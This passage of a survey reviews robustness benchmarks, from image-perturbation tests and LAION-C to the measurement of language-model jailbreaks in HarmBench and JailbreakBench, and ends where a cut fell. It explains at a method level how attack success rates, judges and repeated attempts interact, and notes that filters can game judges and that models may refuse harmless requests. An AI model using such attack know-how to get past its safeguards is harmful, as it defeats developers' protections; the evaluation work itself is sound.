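Robey and colleagues' probabilistic robustness, which forgives a small share $\rho$ of the perturbations around each image, is a deliberate compromise between the average and the worst case. As a formula, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(f(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big)\le\rho\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is a random perturbation from the allowed set. Suppose random perturbations never fool a network on one image, fool it 0.5% of the time on another, and 30% of the time on a third. Robust accuracy is 33%, because only the first image is entirely safe. With $\rho=0.01$ the score is 67%. The average accuracy over all perturbations is 90%.

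For training, they replaced the maximum loss in Madry's formula with the loss that only a share $\rho$ of perturbations exceed. This loss is hard to optimise directly, so in practice they minimise the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations, known in finance as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Small values of $\rho$ make this close to adversarial training, and large values make it close to ordinary training on noisy images.

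An input can pass a probabilistic robustness test and still have failures that an attacker can find. In the example, the second image passes at $\rho=0.01$, but someone trying random perturbations would need only about 200 attempts on average to find one that fools the model. Square Attack is allowed 5,000 queries, and a gradient attack would probably need only a few steps.

*PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for probabilistic robustness. In one of its comparisons, on small ImageNet pictures, a network trained with CVaR classified 63.7% of ordinary images correctly, and one trained with PGD classified 51.6% correctly. Under attack, the CVaR network scored 0% and the PGD network about 18 to 22%. The PGD network also had better probabilistic scores, so in this comparison training for the worst case was the better way to achieve probabilistic robustness.

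### Does the standard test still hold?

AutoAttack is still the default. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the standard tool of the reference benchmark. But other work has questioned whether four attacks chosen in 2020 are the right ones. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposed having a program, rather than experts, assemble the set from AutoAttack's components.

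Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared attacks in *AttackBench*. Researchers who proposed new attacks had usually shown them beating older ones under conditions the researchers chose. Cinà and colleagues gave every attack the same query budget and measured how close it came to the best results found by all the attacks combined. They ran more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations, and only a few consistently did better than the rest. Some had faults that kept them from finding good solutions or from running at all. Such faults can raise a defence's score in a ranking, and the score alone doesn't reveal them.

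The computing time needed for evaluation is a more everyday problem. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB as too weak to matter for its models and used only a quarter of the test images to save time. Its scores were about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. This doesn't undermine comparisons within the paper, but half a point is about a third of the gain that set the current record.

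AutoAttack also gives little information about undefended networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many ordinary image classifiers and found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy. The study used FGSM and PGD instead, because these weaker attacks left differences to measure. Its main conclusions mostly stayed the same under AutoAttack. The weaker attacks were adequate for comparing models, but the resulting scores could not support a claim of security.

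The main objection to a fixed test is that designers can adapt to it. Amini and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ by the accuracy they gave under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one of the four attacks later used to evaluate the network. They found a similar pattern on the training images, which suggests that the choice of $\alpha$ wasn't just lucky on the test set, but it could still be fitted to the attack. Croce and colleagues foresaw the problem and invited adaptive attacks from outside researchers, which worked at least once, with the differential-equation defence. But this relies on volunteers, who get less credit for breaking other people's defences than for proposing new ones.

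Evaluation was worse before AutoAttack. Four defences from papers of 2019 and 2020 are at the bottom of the *Initial Query* list, with accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. Finding such failures used to take an expert and a good deal of time for each paper. Now a defence that fails the four attacks can be publicly shown to fail within hours or days of computing, and one that passes has met a minimum that many published defences did not. Croce and Hein asked only for this minimum when they described AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any new defense".

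The fixed threat model is harder to defend on these grounds, because better attacks would not widen it. In 2021 Croce and colleagues listed extensions they might add, including changes to a few pixels, combinations of limits, and perturbations not seen in training. Bunzel's 2026 study used all four adversarial rankings then available on RobustBench, and they had the same datasets and limits as in 2021.

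## 2021–2026: benchmarks as a safety research programme, and the effect of scale

Hendrycks had helped build ImageNet-C, which averages over ordinary damage to images, and Carlini had criticised DEEPSEC for averaging over attacks. In 2021 they and their colleagues published a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which set out four problems: making models withstand hazards, spotting hazards early, giving models the right goals, and reducing risks in the institutions that use them. They listed robustness first and, under that heading, asked first for more benchmarks.

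### The case for measuring safety

Hendrycks and colleagues start their argument from rare events. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs overreacted to an oddity in the market, reacted to one another, and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Even a stop sign can appear in many unusual forms. It may be tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, and a driver should ignore one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Driving systems trained on petabytes of road data still failed on unusual roads. Companies have much more reason to make a product work in ordinary conditions than to prepare it for something nobody has seen, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that systems must be "unusually robust".

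They wanted benchmarks that would stress-test systems and "find their breaking points". These could include extreme shifts that are hard even for people, simulated data, and simulated worlds in which a sudden shock permanently changes what follows. They thought human performance was too low a target, because the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic had shown how badly groups of people cope with rare disasters. They advised researchers studying attacks to look beyond small pixel changes and not to concentrate on any single simplified problem. They also hoped that robustness to attackers and robustness to rare events were linked, so that a system built for an adversary's worst case would cope better with extreme events that arise by chance.

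They argued for starting early. They cited an estimate that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development, and noted that a peer-reviewed proof of the four-colour theorem went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw. Expert review alone may therefore miss flaws that years of testing would expose, which favours public benchmarks because they let many people test the same method for a long time.

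*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2024) describes a benchmark as an implicit competition. Benchmark scores let developers show that one model beats another and give policymakers information about what models can do, so benchmarks also affect where effort and funding go. The paper opens with a remark by the computer scientist David Patterson: "For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field."

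A benchmark of rare events can contain only events that somebody thought of. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, points out that a system in use meets far more inputs than any evaluation does, so failures too rare to appear in testing can still occur. It therefore recommends arguing that a large group of AI systems can tolerate the failure of some members, because nobody can show that every member will always behave.

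The 2021 agenda also quotes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to machines, because a program told to maximise a measurable proxy for what people want will exploit the proxy's errors. It also applies to researchers who compete on a robustness score.

### The door marked "Everything Else"

Raji, Bender and three co-authors made the opposing argument in the same year, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. It has a room for carrots and another for things that can tickle you. The last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outdoors.

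Their objection concerns *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what its users say it measures. They examined ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, because researchers treated scores on them as progress in vision and language understanding. Neither benchmark's material was selected according to a theory of these abilities. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing or an awkward format. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, about 45% of the images came from the United States and roughly 1% each from China and India.

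Raji and her co-authors also repeat the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint about averaging accuracy across tasks. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for classifying irises, but deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or more. Both scores run from 0 to 100, so they are easy to average, but a point of accuracy isn't worth the same in each task.

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" recommended using benchmarks for well-defined tasks with a known context. For broader qualities, it recommended test items designed around particular skills, audits, analysis of errors by subgroup, and experiments that remove one part of a system to learn what it contributes, rather than larger benchmarks.

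Neither of their two cases is a robustness benchmark, but a benchmark can cover robustness even less completely than vision, because there are always unforeseen events that it leaves out. ImageNet-C covers 15 kinds of image corruption, and a good score on all of them does not show that a model handles the unexpected. A bad score still reveals a weakness, as Carlini and colleagues had argued in 2019 about tests with small perturbations. Benchmarks can therefore find breaking points, as Hendrycks and colleagues asked, but they are much less suited to certifying that none remain.

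### CLIP and the web

By the time the agenda appeared, the largest gain on natural shifts had come from CLIP, a model trained without any robustness method. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP learned to match images with their captions from a very large web collection. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each category and picking the closest, so it can sort ImageNet's pictures without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

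Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven naturally shifted image datasets, the kind on which Taori and colleagues had found that most robustness methods did almost nothing. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets by up to 75%. A gap can also shrink because a model does worse on ImageNet, and *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) notes that the large version of CLIP lost some ImageNet accuracy. But CLIP also had much higher effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on shifted images with that of other models that have the same ImageNet accuracy.

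CLIP differed from earlier models in its loss function, training images and use of captions, so the cause of its gain in robustness was unclear. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the role of language by training models on ImageNet photographs, some with captions and some with ordinary labels. On most natural shifts, both kinds of model showed the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted data, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP. This suggests that the web images caused the gain. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* argues instead that training on captions improves robustness.

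If the web images were the cause, they could have helped in two ways. Varied training data might teach a model features that work under new conditions. Or the web images might already include the test conditions, in which case CLIP had seen many sketches and blurred photographs during training, and the tests did not present it with a distribution shift.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second explanation. They removed images from the training data that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's training images do, then trained new models. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models with the same ordinary accuracy. They concluded that close resemblance to the test sets could not by itself explain CLIP's results.

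This is good evidence that CLIP had not largely memorised the tests. CLIP may still have trained on similar kinds of images, because removing the images most like a particular set of sketches may leave many other drawings in the data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study and a 2024 follow-up as showing that test sets defined by their style overlap with LAION-400M, a public web collection of images and captions. Such overlap is compatible with the evidence against memorisation, since a model can have seen images of a certain kind without depending on them.

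### LAION-C

ImageNet-C tests robustness to unseen corruptions only if models haven't trained on them. That was a fair assumption when researchers trained on ImageNet's clean photographs and promised not to add the benchmark's 15 corruptions. But the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, and Li and colleagues easily found examples like ImageNet-C's by searching LAION for the names of its corruptions and related ideas. Training on such data breaks the benchmark's rule, even if nobody intends to.

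Li and colleagues designed six distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web. The table describes each one and gives the accuracy of a large web-trained network before and after they trained it further on distorted images.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
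| Vertical lines | redraws it as bent vertical line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | shifts horizontal bands and colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | pastes pieces of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

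The benchmark groups 285 of ImageNet's categories into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people can take the same test. It has 273 photographs for each broad category and applies every distortion to them at five strengths, which makes about 131,000 images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on it, and ran the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset.

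They offered three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. Besides the search, they compared difficulty. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, scores had levelled off, while on LAION-C they were lower and varied widely. They also calculated the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares two image collections by the features that a neural network extracts from them. If the features have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, then

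$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature this is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, so it grows as the averages or the spreads move further apart. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

Difficulty is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because Li and colleagues chose the distortion strengths and set the strongest level so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than guessing. The distances are more convincing, but part of each would exist without any distortion, since both benchmarks start from ImageNet photographs, which already differ from the web at large. The table may be the best evidence, because average accuracy over the six distortions rose from about 57% to 88% after training on them. The distorted pictures therefore still contained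 enough information to classify them, and the network had lacked experience with them. Li and colleagues ran this experiment to prove that the test was solvable, and warned that the network had probably learned cues that a person would not use.

### People against models

Nineteen students each completed 600 trials of the test in a darkened laboratory, 11,400 in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They received a bonus for good scores.

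For each distortion, Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best model. The two performed similarly on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. Li and colleagues called this a paradigm shift, because people had vastly outperformed models in similar experiments a few years earlier.

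The comparison takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately in each condition, so it shows that some model can match people on each distortion, not that a single model can match them on all. The 2.5-second time limit also matters, since someone who needed to identify a half-hidden object in practice would look for longer.

Li and colleagues also checked whether models and people made mistakes on the same images. If two observers are right on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the images, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on a share $e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. With $o$ as the share on which this actually happens, the *error consistency* is

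$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}.$$

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images. If this happens on 76% of images, then $\kappa=0.08/0.32=0.25$. Between people and models, the values ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as in earlier studies with older models. So the newer models scored higher, but their errors were no more like people's. A person supervising such a model would have trouble predicting which images it will get wrong, even if its average accuracy is high.

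### A new test or a new ranking

LAION-C made it easier again to rank models. Among nine models trained on web data, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other common benchmarks of this kind. Whether LAION-C also does the job ImageNet-C was designed to do depends on what that job was.

Some users wanted to know whether a camera would work in fog, and they have no reason to mind that the model trained on foggy pictures. Saturation on ImageNet-C is good news for them, because it means that models have largely dealt with a real problem, at least on average.

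Other users treated ImageNet-C as a sample of all unforeseen image damage. It can no longer serve that purpose for web-trained models, and LAION-C is a better sample for now. But LAION-C is less realistic, because ordinary damage is already on the web and a distortion that is new to the model will usually be one that few users ever meet. Li and colleagues accept this and describe their benchmark as a stand-in for unseen challenges. It has only six distortions, and Mintun and colleagues had found that leaving out two of ten new corruptions could erase a method's apparent advantage. A good check would be whether the ranking on LAION-C predicts the ranking on other strange distortions that Li and colleagues did not design.

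LAION-C will also lose its novelty. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, as Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked for ImageNet-C. Researchers can follow this rule when they pick a training set by hand, but a company that collects billions of images from the web may gather the distorted pictures, or imitations of them, without noticing.

The headline score is still an average over distortions and strengths, so the network in the table could score about 57% before the extra training even though it classified only a quarter of the pictures with stickers correctly.

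### Which robustness scores follow capability

CLIP's gain raised a general problem with using benchmarks to measure safety. If a larger model trained on more data scores higher on a robustness test, its developers can present the result as progress on safety even though they did no specific safety work. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. Two of them, Hendrycks and Basart, had helped create ImageNet-A, one of the benchmarks they criticize.

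They measured how closely each safety benchmark follows general ability. For language models, they started with 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning and proceeded as follows:

1. They put the scores in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. They found the *first principal component* of the table, the set of benchmark weights $\mathrm{PC}_1$ along which the models differ most.
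3. They gave model $i$ the capability score $(B\cdot\mathrm{PC}_1)_i$, a weighted sum of its results.
4. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

Across 26 chat models, a single number, the first component, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, so a model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the rest. Spearman's correlation, used in the last step, is 100% when the two rankings are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. With five models, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers it from 100% to 90%.

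For comparison, two of the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet. The robustness results are below, with every score arranged so that higher means safer.

| Test | Where its inputs came from | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
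| ImageNet-A | photographs that an earlier network misclassified | 97.9% |
| ANLI | questions on which earlier language models failed | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | edited questions that fooled earlier language models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | stronger word changes, aimed at three later models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | prompts that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | prompts that another language model wrote | −42.8% |
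| GCG | strings of text that a gradient search found | −28.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | pixel changes computed for each model | −41.8% |

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model give help its developers trained it to refuse. The unaltered questions in AdvGLUE had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, so the word changes seem to have added little to the test as a measure of robustness.

ImageNet-A's figure fits what Taori and colleagues had found in 2020, when better models quickly recovered accuracy on photographs chosen because one older network misclassified them. Ren and colleagues suggested that such collections may once have measured something separate from general performance but had become hard to distinguish from it.

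Ren and colleagues interpreted the table as a contrast between static tests, whose inputs never change, and dynamic attacks. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks, because the three jailbreak sets are also fixed. They contain attacks that other researchers had developed, and every model received the same prompts. PGD is the only test in the table that searches for a new input against each model. Another explanation fits the language results at least as well. A model succeeds on ANLI and AdvGLUE by answering correctly, which is what capability consists of, but it succeeds on a jailbreak test by refusing, and a more capable model is not necessarily more inclined to refuse. Ren and colleagues found a similar split among tests of ethics. Scores for recognising moral considerations had a correlation of 82.2% with capability, while scores for ethical behaviour in text adventure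 games had a correlation of −49.9%.

The PGD figure is also hard to interpret, because Ren and colleagues calculated it on adversarially trained classifiers, including one ResNet-50 design trained at 14 strengths of defence. Stronger adversarial training makes a network harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary images, so such a group would show a negative correlation whatever the effect of scale. The ImageNet-A figure comes from a different set of mostly ordinary models, so the two figures don't compare the same models on two kinds of test. The RobustBench records suggest that size and data help against gradient attacks once developers use adversarial training. More importantly for safety, the ordinary growth of models had not provided that resistance.

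The correlations also depend on the range of models. The chat models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and almost any test that requires reading will put the smallest and largest in the same order. A benchmark could have a high correlation over that range and still distinguish usefully between two models of equal ability. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

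### Controls that people stopped using

ImageNet-C had guarded against this confusion with the relative mean corruption error, which adjusts for errors on clean images. Ren and colleagues say that later work drifted from such measures towards evaluations that correlate more closely with capability, and they cite CLIP as the example. That example is debatable because Radford and colleagues reported effective robustness, which also adjusts for ordinary accuracy. But Ren and colleagues' general point about incentives is plausible. There is nobody to enforce a rule that researchers should hold the model constant and compare only methods, and once a score becomes popular, the easiest way to raise it is to use a better model.

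They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that designers build an adjustment for capability into the score. They also advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist in larger models rather than those that larger models will probably solve. They do not share the hope that any measurable safety goal is worth pursuing, since by their count around half of the safety benchmarks they tested mostly followed capability and computing power.

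Later work has measured the link between computing power and ordinary benchmark scores more precisely. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed for a given amount of training computation. They fitted a curve to earlier models and tested it on the next generation. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring below the curve was less than two percentage points from the expected 98%. None of the six is a robustness benchmark. But if a robustness test follows capability as closely as ANLI does, a developer could largely predict its future scores from the computing budget, and a rise would be weak evidence that work on robustness had helped.

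### Robustness as a by-product

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from a similar pattern. They argued that once a model has mastered a task, it becomes robust on that task without special effort, so researchers could spend less time measuring robustness.

By robustness they meant that a model gives the same answer when the same question arrives in a different form. They took 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from judging film reviews to graduate-level science, and gave each example to nine models in 24 versions. The versions differed in wording, in the worked examples supplied, in the randomness of the model's output, or in added noise such as a meaningless string of characters. That made about 130,000 answers. With $V$ as the set of versions and $m(x_i^v)$ as the model's answer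 to version $v$ of example $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[m(x_i^{v})=m(x_i^{v'})\ \text{for all } v,v'\in V\big].$$

An example counts as a failure if even one of its 24 answers changes. Like robust accuracy, this score is based on the worst case for each input, but it does not measure whether the answers are correct.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this score across models and datasets. Some of that link is automatic, since a model that is always right is always consistent. But the models were more consistent than their accuracy alone would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random would answer all 24 versions correctly for only $0.97^{24}$, or 48%, of the examples. On the film reviews, models with 95 to 97% accuracy were consistent on 81 to 94% of examples, while random errors would have produced 33 to 54%. Their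 errors were concentrated on a few difficult reviews. An independent benchmark of questions about tables showed a similar link between accuracy and robustness, with a correlation of 0.91 across datasets.

The pooled figure hides differences between models, however. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. Accuracy predicts consistency well across six datasets partly because the datasets differ so much in difficulty, so the relationship is less useful for choosing a model for a single task.

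The film review results also look different in the worst case. These models misjudged 3 to 5% of reviews, but at least one of the 24 versions changed the answer on 6 to 19% of reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that mastered tasks like this one are ready for real use. That is reasonable for a company sorting thousands of reviews, but someone trying to fool the system could change the answer on up to 19% of reviews by trying 24 harmless rewordings, none of which came from a search for weaknesses.

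Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no strong attacks and no closed commercial models, and they leave to later work whether adversarial robustness follows the same pattern. The nearest evidence in these studies comes from Ren and colleagues, who found that the more capable chat models of 2024 tended to do slightly worse against jailbreaks.

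## 2023–2026: robustness scores for language models

Researchers who test language models against jailbreaks usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that make a model do what it should refuse or avoid. By early 2024 many papers reported this rate, but their figures were hard to compare. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine test setups in earlier papers, with few overlapping comparisons. Even the maximum length allowed for the model's answer could change the measured rate by up to 30%.

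### HarmBench and the average over attempts

HarmBench is a common test with 510 harmful behaviours that a model should not help with: 200 short requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests with a passage of context and 110 with an image. Mazeika and colleagues included the requests with context or images because a search engine can often answer a short general request, so a model that complies with one adds little harm.

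For a behaviour $b$, an attack method produces $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. Write $f(x_i)$ for the model's answer, and let the judge $J$ return 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J\big(f(x_i),b\big).$$

Averaging over behaviours gives one number for each pair of attack and model. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and reserved 410 of the behaviours as a test set that nobody may use to tune an attack or a defence. No attack worked well on every model, and no defence stopped every attack. Robustness did not depend on a model's size, which is consistent with Ren and colleagues' later finding that jailbreak robustness is only weakly linked to capability.

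The formula divides each success by the number of failures around it. Someone who fails with nine prompts and succeeds with the tenth has a success rate of 10%, and has the harmful answer. The score that DEEPSEC's critics had wanted for images, adapted to prompts, would take the best result over all methods $g$ and all their prompts before averaging over the set of behaviours $\mathcal{B}$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\;\max_{g,i}\;J\big(f(x_{g,i}),b\big).$$

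A high number is bad here, so the minimum over attacks has become a maximum.

### The judge

Scoring a language model's robustness requires judging whether its answers are harmful, whereas an image classifier's answers can be checked against the correct category. Early papers searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack, even if it was useless. Most later work uses another language model to judge the answers.

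*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) tested six such judges on 300 pairs of prompt and answer. Three experts labelled the 200 pairs that came from jailbreak attempts, with about 95% agreement. The other 100 were harmless pairs that resemble harmful ones.

| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Harmless answers judged harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
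| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

These errors change the measured success rate. If the true rate is $r$, and a judge wrongly flags a share $h$ of the harmless answers and misses a share $m$ of the harmful ones, the measured rate is $(1-m)r+h(1-r)$. With Llama-3-70B, the judge that Chao and colleagues found effective, a true rate of 50% would be measured as 53%, but a true rate of 1% would be measured as 12.4% and a true rate of zero as 11.6%. The real distortion is probably smaller, because a plain refusal is easier to judge than the confusing examples in this test. Still, a measured success rate of a few percent can be largely due to the judge's mistakes.

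A judge can also favour a particular defence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a defence that filters the model's answers with a program similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful text. Mazeika and colleagues tried to guard against such problems by testing judges on unusual cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies. Several judges from earlier papers failed the test.

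### Fixed attacks and open submissions

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. Two of its makers, Croce and Andriushchenko, had also built RobustBench, which runs the same four attacks on every model. JailbreakBench standardises the defences and the judge but leaves the attack open, because Chao and colleagues expected the best attack to differ from one defence to the next. They warn that attack prompts prepared on an undefended model and replayed against a defended one give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

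The leaderboard therefore accepts any attack, including adaptive ones, and publishes the prompts so that others can check the result. Each entry lists the success rate, the attacker's access to the model and, where known, the average number of queries. In the 2024 entries for one defended version of Llama-2-7B, the averages ran from 25 queries to 12.8 million. Two attacks with equal success rates would pose very different threats if their query counts differed this much. Because the leaderboard relies on submissions, a defence looks strong until someone submits an attack that beats it.

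A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Chao and colleagues therefore paired each harmful behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a fake charity's business model with one for a description of businesses that have illegally used donations. The share of harmless requests that a model refuses shows how much usefulness was lost in achieving a low attack success rate.

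MLCommons, an industry consortium, produced a benchmark for finished products. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the team behind its 2024 trial version listed faults that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked to remove those faults from the successor, AILuminate. They found many more, including some that nobody knew how to fix. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) presented version 1.0, with contributors from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Meta, the European Commission's AI Office and many other organizations. Such broad participation helps a standard gain acceptance, but it also means that some of the companies that sell language models helped write the test for them.

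### One attempt and a hundred

An attack success rate usually describes a single attempt, but few attackers stop after one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p=0.01$, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 99% in 500. A developer may therefore report a 1% attack success rate for a model that an attacker expects to get past within an afternoon.

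Real attempts are not independent, and an average of 1% can describe very different situations. For example, an attacker might want one harmful answer and know 100 ways to ask for it.

| What lies behind the 1% | What the attacker does | Chance of success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every wording works 1% of the time | anything | 63% |
| Half the wordings work 2% of the time, the rest never | picks one at random and repeats it | 43% |
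| One wording always works, the rest never | picks one at random and repeats it | 1% |
| One wording always works, the rest never | tries each wording once | 100% |

The formula overstates the risk from someone who keeps sending the same message if the model reliably refuses it. It understates the risk from someone who varies the message, especially if they learn from each refusal. However, a company may notice a long run of suspicious requests and close the account, which would limit further attempts. The single-attempt rate doesn't reflect these differences, so a useful report would also give the success rate after a stated number of attempts and explain how the attacker chose them.

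Mazeika and colleagues made their test repeatable by having each model always pick its most probable next word, so that a prompt always gets the same answer. Products commonly add some randomness, however, so a prompt that fails once may work on a later try.

### Forecasting the worst of a million queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, measured this randomness directly. Their *elicitation probability* $p(x)$ is the chance that a randomly drawn answer to the query $x$ shows a given behaviour. Many queries that a model almost always refused had a small probability above zero. If $n$ different queries each get one answer, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is

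$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big),$$

which reduces to the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. This total can be high even if no single query is likely to work.

A test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model receives billions a day, so the most dangerous queries will probably be missing from the test. Jones and colleagues estimated them from the ones just below. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests a regular pattern for its growth:

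$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}.$$

The method fits the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extends the curve to larger numbers of queries. For example, one query in 100 might have a probability above 0.1% ($10^{-3}$), and one in 1,000 a probability above 1% ($10^{-2}$). The exponent shrinks by a third between these two points, and on this curve it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. The next exponents are −1.33 and −0.89, so the worst query in 10,000 should work about 4.6% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

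Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on questions about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They drew both the small test sets and the simulated deployments from 100,000 machine-written questions, and used test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst-case probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions. The average error was a factor of about 50, but the large errors occurred mostly where the probabilities were tiny.

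Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale word. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues' forecasting method assumes that queries in use resemble those in the test, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. They did not study such shifts, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's refusals. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries. The forecast therefore covers the worst query likely to turn up by chance, which is what matters for accidents, but an attacker may find a much worse one.

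Drawing thousands of answers to measure one small probability is expensive, and Jones and colleagues suggested *importance sampling* as a remedy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it. The evaluators alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw answers $o$ from the copy, and correct for the alteration:

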